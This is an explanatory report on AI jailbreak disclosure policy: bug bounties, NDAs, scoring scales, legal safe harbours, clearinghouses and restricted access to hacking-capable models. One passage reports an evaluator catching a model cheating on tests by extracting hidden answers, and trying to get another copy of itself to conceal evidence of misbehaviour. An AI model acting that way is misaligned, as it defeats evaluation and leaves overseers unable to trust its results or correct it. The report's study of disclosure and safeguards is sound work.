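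Anthropic tested weaker models on the tasks in Amazon's report, which shows that a rough comparison is possible. Outsiders can repeat such a test if they have the tasks, and its results are much better evidence than a developer's impression of how dangerous an answer looks.

Self-grading is a bigger problem because capability gain is hard to score. Resilient Cyber argues that a framework will lack credibility if it is owned by the companies whose models it is used to grade, and Techzine describes Anthropic as trying to write a rulebook for the whole industry. Anthropic bans lowering the provisional level, but the ban applies only after someone has scored the axes. A developer that wants a low rating can instead score capability gain at zero, which ends the process.

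Developers have a reasonable case for doing the first assessment, because they hold the records of past attempts and can compare a jailbroken model's answers with those of an unguarded model. Publishing the scoring axes is better than keeping the criteria private, because critics can dispute a particular score instead of a company's general assurance that a finding is minor. But critics need to see the jailbreak to do that. Keeping a report confidential lowers the jailbreak's discoverability score, but it also leaves fewer people able to check the other three scores.

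Resilient Cyber proposes moving work on the scale to a body with wider membership, preferably OWASP, a non-profit known for its software security standards, which has been developing an AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The newsletter's author helped found that project and acknowledges the bias. The project's founding members also include representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the National Security Agency, so the companies would still have influence over the scale but would no longer own it. Changing the owner wouldn't be enough if developers still scored their own jailbreaks. A clearinghouse could keep the prompt confidential, give the finding to two scorers who don't work for the developer, and publish their scores alongside the developer's.

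The last objection is that both scales cover only hacking. Neither would rate the chemical and biological answers from the jailbreak that NBC News used to get weapons instructions. Anthropic can fairly reply that it's easier to start with one field, and that hacking has scanners and public exploits to compare a model against. An earlier system from the AI security group 0DIN covers more subjects. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes its tests for illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. Each test scores a model's output from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. This measures how far the safeguard failed, but a model could get a high score by repeating information already available in a library book.

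0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* also gives a higher severity score to a technique that works on several companies' models, which neither Anthropic nor the Forum does directly. The engineer's jailbreak would score higher under this system, published or not, because it also worked on Birch's model.

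## What private reporting channels exist, and what may researchers say afterwards?

According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks in August 2026. How long a finder must keep a jailbreak confidential depends on the developer and what the jailbreak is for. Both companies pay for jailbreaks that extract dangerous biological information and require finders to keep them confidential. Anthropic also accepts jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking, and it doesn't pay for these but lets finders publish them. Under Anthropic's draft scale, keeping a jailbreak confidential can lower its severity score.

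### The biology bounties

OpenAI opened a biology bounty for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (OpenAI, 2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that made the model answer all five of the company's biosafety questions in a fresh conversation without setting off its moderation. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a permanent programme for GPT-5.6 and later models and doubled the reward to $50,000. It may pay smaller sums for partial success.

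Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and OpenAI chooses who takes part. Everyone it accepts signs a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract not to reveal certain information. For GPT-5.5, the NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. In July, OpenAI announced that participants would sign an NDA but did not give its terms.

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets past the company's classifiers and extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Successful applicants get free access to a copy of the latest model with its public safeguards, and can submit reports at any time. Anthropic decides how much to pay using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

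Participants may tell people that the programme exists and that Anthropic selected them. They need permission to reveal almost anything else, including the questions, details of the classifiers, and any jailbreak they found, even one that Anthropic has already fixed. Anthropic may use, share or publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely. A researcher could therefore need the company's consent to add anything to what it has published about her own jailbreak.

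Barton-Cooper and Gleave think it is legally unclear whether a participant bound by one of these agreements may warn a competitor whose model is vulnerable to the same jailbreak. She could argue that what she learned by testing the competitor's model is not the first company's secret, but the prompt is the same, and few independent researchers could afford to test that argument in court. It is similarly unclear whether she may warn a government. Anthropic lists no exception for doing so, though a court might hesitate to enforce an NDA against someone who had warned officials about a weapon.

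Some qualified people may be staying away. When OpenAI announced the GPT-5.5 bounty, commenters on the forum Hacker News complained that participants had no recourse if the company rejected a submission. One, who said the subject matched their interests, wrote that "signing an NDA in this area is a lot to ask". Forum comments can't show how many skilled testers declined. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and later reviewed Amazon's Fable report, has asked why anyone would sign an NDA to tell an organisation what is wrong with it, especially when it may not pay. For some people, $50,000 is reason enough to sign, but a tester who finds nothing that qualifies is still bound by the NDA and receives no payment.

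### Anthropic's open programme for hacking jailbreaks

In early July 2026, Anthropic invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with hacking. Submissions go through HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone may submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other developers whose models have the same weakness.

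They attribute the difference between Anthropic's two programmes to outside pressure, since a biological jailbreak is hardly less serious than a hacking one. The timing supports them, because the US government had just taken Fable 5 off the market over a hacking jailbreak, which gave Anthropic a strong incentive to show that it handled such reports well. But Anthropic already offered similar terms for ordinary software flaws. Its general bounty policy of 7 May, a month before the Fable order, supported researchers' right to publish and promised never to stop them from reporting similar flaws to other organisations. Pressure probably explains why the programme for hacking jailbreaks exists, but its terms owe more to the customs of software security.

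Under the May policy, researchers must not reveal a flaw, or even its existence, to the public or a third party until Anthropic confirms in writing that they may, and Anthropic sets no deadline for confirming. If coordination works the same way for jailbreaks, a finder could have a right to publish but never be able to use it. A fixed limit, like the 90 days that Stanley allows for open-source projects, would prevent this.

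That general policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, but Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. A researcher who won't sign an NDA can therefore email Anthropic a biological jailbreak, but she has no clear assurance about how the company will treat her or her report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that she has nowhere to disclose the jailbreak safely.

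### What the other developers accept

OpenAI also has a public programme that accepts some safety problems but not jailbreaks. OpenAI (2026) launched it in March for cases such as hidden text that hijacks a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data, provided the attack works at least half the time. OpenAI directs people with jailbreaks to its occasional private campaigns on particular harms. It may reward other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix, but it decides case by case. If Alder had OpenAI's rules, the water engineer could not count on any programme accepting her report. Under Anthropic's rules, she could submit her jailbreak and later publish, provided it worked on Alder's equivalent of Fable 5.

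Google pays for reports of some AI flaws, but not for jailbreaks. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported that Google excluded jailbreaks from the dedicated reward programme it announced in October 2025, although it encourages people to report them by other means. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried two of the reporting options inside Google's chatbot. A thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" produced no acknowledgement, and a form for reporting unlawful content came with a warning that Google may take no action. Neither had a place to describe the method used to get a bad answer, which could help Google prevent similar ones.

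Meta limited its bug bounties to privacy and security issues, such as attacks that extract a model's training data, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025). Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that Meta still excluded jailbreaks a year later.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, accepts jailbreak reports by email but does not pay for them. xAI paid between $250 and $20,000 for security flaws in its products and directed jailbreak reports to its safety team's inbox. X, which has its own bounty policy, directs them to the same inbox. Barton-Cooper sent his universal jailbreak there in October 2025, with screenshots of several harmful answers, and received only an automated reply.

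One unanswered email doesn't show how the company treats other reports, and he had no way to find out whether its staff had acted on this one. FAR.AI's later tests are discouraging, though, because they broke Grok 4.5 hundreds of times using publicly available techniques.

The three channels that accept jailbreaks on published terms compare as follows.

| | OpenAI, biology | Anthropic, biology | Anthropic, hacking (Fable 5) |
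|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | Applicants OpenAI accepts | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Anyone |
| Highest payment | $50,000 | $35,000 | None |
| NDA | Yes | Yes | No |
| Publication by the finder | Only with consent | Only with consent, even after a fix | Yes, once Anthropic agrees the timing |
| Telling other developers | Unclear | Unclear without consent | Yes |
| Telling governments | No stated exception | No stated exception | No NDA to prevent it |

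The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind the same C+ for risk assessment in summer 2026. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−. Researchers can't learn much about reporting from such broad grades, because Anthropic accepts reports of some jailbreaks from anyone, while Google has no programme for them.

### Why developers exclude jailbreaks or demand secrecy

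The companies that exclude jailbreaks mostly argue that bounties are the wrong tool. OpenAI's earlier bounty policy, in a 2024 copy on Bugcrowd, described model safety issues as "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and asked people to report them through a separate form. Its 2026 programme makes an exception for flaws with a discrete remedy, which follows the same reasoning.

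Google raises more practical objections in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. It argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, that staff would struggle to identify duplicate reports, and that the supply of jailbreaks may be infinite. Reports are also hard to verify because a model may respond differently to the same input. If an attack fails when Google's staff try it, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works once in a hundred attempts.

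These are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak. A company could end up paying $1,000 for each rewording of one trick. But OpenAI and Anthropic avoid most of this difficulty by setting their own questions and rewarding only universal jailbreaks, and a minimum success rate, like the one OpenAI uses for hijacked agents, would exclude attacks that seldom work. Google's point about the user's own session is weaker. An ordinary bug may expose other customers' data, whereas a jailbreak gives answers only to the attacker, but if the attacker used those answers to build a weapon, its victims would be outside that session. None of these objections is a reason for a company not to accept unpaid reports of serious jailbreaks.

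Google also acknowledges that academics and bug hunters keep asking it to accept more kinds of AI flaws. 0DIN already pays for some of this work through a bounty covering models from several companies, including Google, Meta and IBM. Its exclusions vary by model, and for some models it won't pay for bypasses about illegal drugs.

Anthropic says that its NDA protects the confidentiality of the programme. Part of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the biological questions became public, attackers would learn what Anthropic considers most dangerous, and a tester could prepare a prompt that worked on those questions and little else. Secrecy also helps keep working jailbreaks from people who would copy them. Because fixes are often partial, even an old technique may help someone find a variant.

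That doesn't justify an indefinite ban on describing, in general terms, a jailbreak that has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements do more for the companies' reputations than for the public, and they cite legal scholars who found that NDAs in software bounties had begun to undermine coordinated disclosure. Anthropic has written that a malicious finder may sell a jailbreak on the black market if there are no legitimate, well-paid channels for reporting it. That is a reason to pay people who report jailbreaks, but Anthropic could do so without requiring permanent silence.

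Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suspect that fear of lawsuits makes some companies reluctant to acknowledge reports. As evidence that developers worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony for a bill limiting liability for mass harm from frontier AI. OpenAI later withdrew its support for the bill. But it also runs one of the two paid programmes, so worry about liability evidently hasn't stopped it from inviting reports that might end up in court.

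### The legal risk of testing without permission

A researcher who tests a model outside any programme usually breaks its terms of use. The terms may also prohibit reverse engineering and automated data collection, according to the Bugcrowd contributor who co-wrote *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Yet a safety tester may need to send a model thousands of prompts by script. The developer can close her account without going to court, and could in principle sue her for breach of contract.

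Criminal prosecution is a less likely danger, though a frightening one. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and it also allows civil suits. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with permission to use a database does not break this law merely by using it for an improper purpose. That helps a researcher with an ordinary chatbot account, but the court left open whether a company's written policies can limit what she is authorised to do. Since 2022, the Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith research into security flaws. Someone could still argue that a dangerous chatbot answer is not a security flaw, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

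Copyright law seems a poorer fit, because the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works, while a safeguard classifier mainly controls which questions a model will answer. Researchers still asked for an explicit exemption for testing AI systems. The US Copyright Office advised against it in October 2024, largely because it thought the obstacles came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from this law.

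A safe harbour is a promise made in advance not to sue, ban or prosecute people who test in good faith, and it removes some of these risks. How much it removes depends on who makes the promise. Anthropic promises in its general bounty policy not to take legal action over research that follows its rules, but decides for itself whether a researcher acted in good faith. Jailbreaks are out of scope, so someone who emails one to the company can't be sure the promise covers her.

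Anthropic also requires reports to be unconditional and free of threats, and tells researchers not to threaten to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. It needs a rule against extortion, but a fixed publication date is meant to put pressure on the developer, and a company could describe "I will publish in 90 days" as a condition or a threat. The rule would be safer for researchers if it stated that giving notice of a publication date, with reasonable time for repairs, is neither a condition nor a threat.

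HackerOne published a standard safe harbour for AI research in January 2026. Organisations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, refrain from legal action, waive some restrictive terms of service and support researchers whom third parties pursue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Authorisation matters most under the computer-misuse law, where it is the central question. Waiving the terms also protects the researcher's account, which a promise not to sue may not do. The commitment binds only the companies that adopt it, so if the engineer tests both Alder and Birch and only Alder has signed up, Birch can still ban her for sending the same prompt.

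### What contracted evaluators can publish

Organisations that test models by arrangement with a developer have permission, so they don't have these legal worries, but they give up some control over publication. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under what it called a standard NDA. OpenAI gave METR access to a version without the usual guardrails and to the model's unedited reasoning, neither of which an outsider could have obtained. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the published account, as METR disclosed in its opening lines.

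METR describes an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information but not change the conclusions. It says it did not alter its conclusions or tone, or make any other change it considered a problem. METR could publish anything that depended only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public can rely on.

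Approval evidently didn't require METR to remove everything embarrassing from its published account. METR reports that it caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on its tests more often than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, but the cheating made this measurement almost meaningless. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR also mentions incidents OpenAI had shared with it, in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

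METR evaluated the model's abilities and behaviour and did not search for jailbreaks, but the same kind of contract could cover a jailbreak search. Outsiders don't see the reports a developer blocks, so the published ones may give too favourable a picture of the arrangement, and no single report can correct for this. An evaluator that hopes to test the developer's next model also has a reason to avoid a dispute over this one. Developers could reduce these doubts by giving up the right to block conclusions and keeping only the right to remove specified confidential details within a few weeks. They could still check for accidental disclosure of sensitive information, which METR considers reasonable.

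### Pliny's withheld technique

Besides contracts and lawsuits, the fear of losing access to a model can keep a finder silent. In July 2026, the jailbreaker Pliny the Liberator said he was withholding a technique because he feared more model bans. He usually posted his results on X and had never depended on bounty programmes for an audience. But after the government took a leading model away from everyone over a jailbreak, people who use these models had a personal reason to keep quiet about the models' flaws.

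The Fable case only partly supports his fear, because the order followed Amazon's private report, not his public claim to have jailbroken the model. A pseudonymous hobbyist's post is less likely to alarm officials than a warning from the head of one of the world's largest companies, but officials who already wanted to restrict a model could cite the post.

Someone who shares his concern won't necessarily feel safer reporting in private, either. To get Fable 5 back on sale, Anthropic promised to notify the US government when it found a significant jailbreak, so an email to Anthropic may reach the same officials the finder hoped to avoid. The promise lets the government learn of dangerous jailbreaks sooner, but it may also reduce the number reported to Anthropic.

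If Pliny told no developer about the technique, the weakness may have stayed open. Outsiders can't judge how much this matters without seeing the technique, but the incentive he described would exist even if it were trivial. For hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5, Anthropic's open programme removed one of the usual obstacles, because he could have used it without signing an NDA. It couldn't give him the assurance he wanted about what the government would do next. Lutnick set no criteria when he reserved the right to restore the controls. Officials could give finders some assurance by stating what kind of jailbreak would justify restricting a model and by committing to have a claim independently tested first.

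### Narrower agreements and better intake

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep NDAs but narrow them. Researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. They could also tell government institutions about it and report a jailbreak to every developer whose models it affected.

Anthropic's hacking programme suggests that a developer can accept such terms, since it goes further and requires no NDA. It is harder to decide what counts as a general description, because even naming a style of prompting can help someone reproduce the attack. An agreement could avoid some arguments by listing what the finder may always publish, such as the model, the date of the report, the type of harm, the severity score and the number of days until the fix. Those facts would let outsiders compare developers and would give an attacker almost nothing to copy.

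The two also want each developer to publish its grading rubric in enough detail for an expert to apply it, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. Senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule that expert, and the company would publish how often this happened, so the public could see if it regularly downgraded findings. This would help people who now submit a jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic and have nowhere to appeal if the company calls it minor.

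Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and AISI welcomed the OpenAI and Anthropic bounties in 2025 as a way to encourage responsible disclosure, Infosecurity Magazine reported. They recommended that companies planning their own bounties define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success. They also advised companies to carry out their own review and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting outsiders, and to make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique reference numbers and tools for copying and sharing an attack.

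This advice would improve several existing channels. With a reference number, Barton-Cooper would have known that someone at xAI had opened a file on his report, and a way to share the exact attack would make it easier for Google to reproduce results. But the two agencies left the most disputed questions open, including how public such programmes should be and how companies should handle an attack that works on several models. A company could also follow all the advice and still permanently bar researchers from discussing what they found.

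### FLARE-AI and the case for a clearinghouse

FLARE-AI, the reporting tool from Longpre and colleagues, addresses some problems that a single company cannot. Researchers from six American universities, including MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, released it in July 2026. Reports sent through it can go directly into CERT/CC's coordination process, and finders don't have to know which team at each developer handles jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have had to find that out through personal contacts.

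The tool can't make a developer answer. If Barton-Cooper had been able to send his xAI report through it, the company might still have ignored him, but CERT/CC would have had a dated copy. A coordinator with a copy can press the company for a reply, warn others, and eventually announce that a problem exists. The possibility of an announcement gives software companies a reason to cooperate. It is less certain how well CERT/CC could use it for jailbreaks, because CERT/CC is known for its work on flaws in code, and judging whether a model's answer would help someone make a pathogen requires a biologist.

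Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposed clearinghouse would bring in such specialists. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one rubric, and notify developers and governments together under a limited embargo. It could also securely store example attacks for developers to train their classifiers on. After the embargo, it would help finders publish with credit and pay them from a fund the developers supply. Unlike the US government's clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities, it would also handle chemical and biological jailbreaks.

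One weakness of Barton-Cooper and Gleave's design is that it would check the identity of everyone who submits a report. The Bugcrowd post argues for anonymous submissions instead. Identity checks make sense before the clearinghouse pays someone or shares another person's jailbreak with them, but less sense for someone who only wants to hand over a dangerous prompt and may fear a ban. The clearinghouse could accept anonymous reports and pay only people who identify themselves.

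Telling governments immediately would also discourage anyone who shares Pliny's fear. An official who gets a report in the first hour, before any developer has reproduced it, is in much the same position as Bessent after Jassy's call. Waiting for a specialist to test the jailbreak on several models, so that the report can include a grade, would delay it by a few days. That delay seems reasonable for most jailbreaks, but not for one that people are already using to cause serious harm.

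A store of the best jailbreaks for every leading model would be an obvious target for thieves and spies. The clearinghouse could limit the damage by deleting full prompts once developers had received them and their fixes had held up, but it would have to keep some examples for training classifiers. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange among its members already raises a similar concern. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would like the Forum to publish how much its members use the exchange, since outsiders can't tell how often they share jailbreaks.

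Funding is another difficulty, because the companies with the most to lose from bad grades would pay for the grading. If they committed several years' funding in advance and had no say in appointments, it would at least be harder for one of them to punish an unwelcome result. As 0DIN's bounty shows, an outside body can buy jailbreaks of a model whose maker runs no bounty for them, so part of the work is possible without the developers' permission. A clearinghouse could begin the same way, with one or two willing developers and a published rule that an embargo expires on a fixed date even if the company hasn't replied.

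## What does restricting access to a model achieve, and who bears the cost?

In February 2019, OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 and held back the full one. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two students had published a replica, so the last months of the delay did very little to prevent misuse.

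GPT-2 was a file that people downloaded, so OpenAI could only decide how much of it to release and when. The leading models of 2026 run on their developers' servers, so a company can admit one user and refuse another. Most current restrictions concern hacking, because the skills that help a defender repair a system also help an attacker break into it.

### Who gets in, and who decides

Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because, in the company's own tests, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, that it did not plan to make the model generally available. It would instead give access to organisations that maintain critical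 software, so they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

The 11 launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. The partners were to use the model for defensive work and share what they learned where possible. Herrera and Nolan write that all the launch partners were American, and that Anthropic consulted US security agencies about the next 40 or so.

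On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, health care or communications. It chose organisations where an attack on their software could cause a catastrophe. A major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving access. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

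The US government gained influence over access as the list of members grew. Officials approved many of the new members and had one cut off. They also used the June export controls to override Anthropic's choice of who could use the successor model, Mythos 5.

OpenAI started its trusted-access programme in February 2026, the month it released the first model it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. It began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people willing to provide more proof that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. The programme is now called Daybreak. Anthropic has a similar scheme, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and moved Glasswing's members into it in October. By late 2026, the two companies offered these tiers:

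| Tier | Work it covers | Can individuals apply? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Yes | Identity check and basic account security |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | No | Background checks, company-controlled devices, at most 75 users |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | No | Review with the US government, at most 25 users |
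| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Code review, malware analysis, incident response | Yes | Identity check and, for individuals, a physical security key |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development | No | Separate approval and stronger verification |

OpenAI also restricted GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities because of its own tests. In one test led by experts, the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to run commands on the computer running it. In another, it started with an ordinary user's account and gained full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, meaning it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

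OpenAI released Astra to the public with its safeguards on and limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. It said Daybreak Blue users would get this access later. According to its help pages, by late 2026 OpenAI still offered reduced refusals on Astra only to Daybreak Red organisations.

None of these restrictions began with an outsider's misuse report. OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards after its agents compromised another company's systems during a hacking test that summer, but it restricted access to the model's strongest abilities because of what its own testers had seen. GPT-5.6's limited preview began with a government request. Only the Fable order followed an outside report.

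### What defenders did with the extra time

In the first month of early access, the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their software, by Anthropic's count. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model.

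Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, have had more difficulty keeping up. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and security firms checked 1,752 of the findings that the model had rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, and 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Someone then has to report each flaw to the maintainers, who have to design, test and release a fix. Several maintainers told Anthropic they were overloaded, and some asked it to slow down.

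By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and knew of 97 patches, according to figures Coopersmith (2026) quotes in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of 629 patches. The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled, from about 1,500 to almost 4,500. At that pace of patching, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

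That estimate probably exaggerates the danger, because some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, many flaws are minor and some reports are wrong. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public ledger after about five months and counted 245 withdrawn findings and 202 fixed ones. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers only 51.3%.

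Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, calculates that maintainers had fixed only 0.8% of Anthropic's 26,153 findings. That figure is a little unfair, because Anthropic had told maintainers about fewer than a tenth of them. Maintainers had fixed about 9% of the findings that Anthropic had reported and not withdrawn. Garrity also points out a discrepancy that is harder to excuse, which is that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patches when the ledger listed 202.

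Anthropic says that a serious bug found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average. That average can only include bugs already patched, which in May were 75 of the 530 serious ones Anthropic had reported.

Defenders can also do a lot without a restricted model. In three weeks, companies used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already generally available, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in their own code, over three times the number of open-source patches Anthropic could count by November. The comparison is weak evidence of which model is better, because a company fixing its own code doesn't have to report a flaw and wait for a volunteer to fix it. But it suggests that the shortage of people to check and repair flaws limits defenders more than the shortage of powerful models.

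Restricting access should also reduce the number of capable attackers. In the economic model behind the honeypot study, it would keep the cost of obtaining attack code high for everyone without access. Restriction probably hinders moderately skilled criminals most, since intelligence services have their own experts. The threat is serious, and in a joint report quoted in CyberScoop, three security organisations described defenders as "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI. But nobody can count the attacks that restriction prevented, so the evidence for this benefit comes from tests of what the models could do.

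### How long the advantage lasts

Defenders lose their advantage once attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. AISI's July 2026 report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates how long this takes for open-weight models by comparing two Chinese models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In AISI's network simulation, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

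AISI therefore estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI gives less weight to the longer figure because it had fewer network simulations than short tasks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about five months behind on the short tasks but did worse in the simulation. CAISI had estimated that the same model was about eight months behind, so the estimate depends a good deal on the tests.

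DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals gave almost no protection, because they were occasional and AISI got past them by asking again. At advertised prices, a full attempt at the network simulation cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 Pro for the price of one with Opus, so they may not need the best model.

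If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps it had measured. Kimi K3, the next major open-weight release, supports that caution. It came out in July, three months after Mythos Preview, and *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models. Still, The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and that its safeguards did not block attack work.

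OpenAI caught up much sooner. Before the end of April, it was selling GPT-5.5 to the public, and the model had matched Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level tasks. An attacker would have had to get past GPT-5.5's safeguards, but AISI's testers had got past an earlier version of those safeguards in six hours. Glasswing's partners therefore had a clear advantage for a few weeks. After that, the advantage depended largely on how well OpenAI's safeguards worked.

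Access can also leak through people on the approved list. If 200 organisations each used the 75 places that Red Team Access allows, 15,000 people would have accounts that someone could misuse or steal. To limit this risk, Anthropic requires access keys to be replaced regularly, and OpenAI forbids customers to resell access. The suspicions about SK Telecom reflected the same worry, although officials have published no evidence that access leaked through the company.

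A rival could also copy a model through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, told Congress that this transfers a model's abilities without its safeguards. Meserole heads the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have a commercial interest in stopping distillation. Limiting access to a short list of vetted users should make it harder to collect answers on a large scale. But cutting off existing users may come too late. Moussouris thinks the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down.

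### The cost to everyone else

Small utilities have much to lose from being left out. Meserole warned that poorly funded operators in water, energy, health care and local government are especially exposed, because automation makes it worthwhile to attack targets that skilled hackers would once have ignored. These operators benefit when Microsoft or the Linux Foundation repairs widely used software, which is a good reason to give large partners access first. But those repairs don't fix flaws in custom software, such as a program that runs one town's pumps.

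The water engineer's employer could apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, which the company says suits most operators of critical infrastructure. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. The utility would have to verify its business, describe its security work and confirm that it replaces its access keys at least every seven days. A utility with no security staff may never apply, or may not know how to use the model if it is accepted.

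Small security firms that test other people's defences face a higher barrier. An established firm can qualify for Red Team Access with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. These requirements are a reasonable way to keep out criminals posing as consultants, but they also exclude skilled teams in their first year. Firms need separate approval to use the model on behalf of clients. Competitors that are already approved can use it to improve their services in the meantime.

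Foreign users' access also depends on the US government. Foreign governments and companies asked for Mythos Preview as soon as Anthropic announced it, but the first partners were American. The list is now much more international, but Anthropic still reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. A European grid operator that wanted this level of testing would therefore need US officials to view its application favourably. The June order also showed foreign users that they could lose a model overnight.

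Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tiers, not for either company's tier that covers exploit development. Daybreak Blue leaves Astra's ordinary safeguards in place. Independent researchers also have to give their legal identity, which rules out anyone who, like Pliny, wants to remain pseudonymous. Anthropic retains members' data by default to watch for misuse. A researcher who has found an undisclosed flaw in someone else's software may be reluctant to put it on another company's servers, as Stanley was when he started the debate about embargoes.

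Restrictions can also disrupt ordinary customers' work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards might mistakenly flag legitimate activity, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. OpenAI also said that when the system monitoring the model pauses a task running through its programming interface, the task stops.

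### Why a restricted model may look safer than it is

A developer that admits fewer users also has fewer people who might report a fault. Suppose, as a made-up example, that each outside user has a 0.5% chance of finding a particular jailbreak. By the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse, the chance that at least one user finds it is 22% with 50 users and more than 99% with 1,000. The safeguard is equally weak in both cases, but the developer with 50 users is much more likely to be able to say truthfully that nobody has reported a jailbreak.

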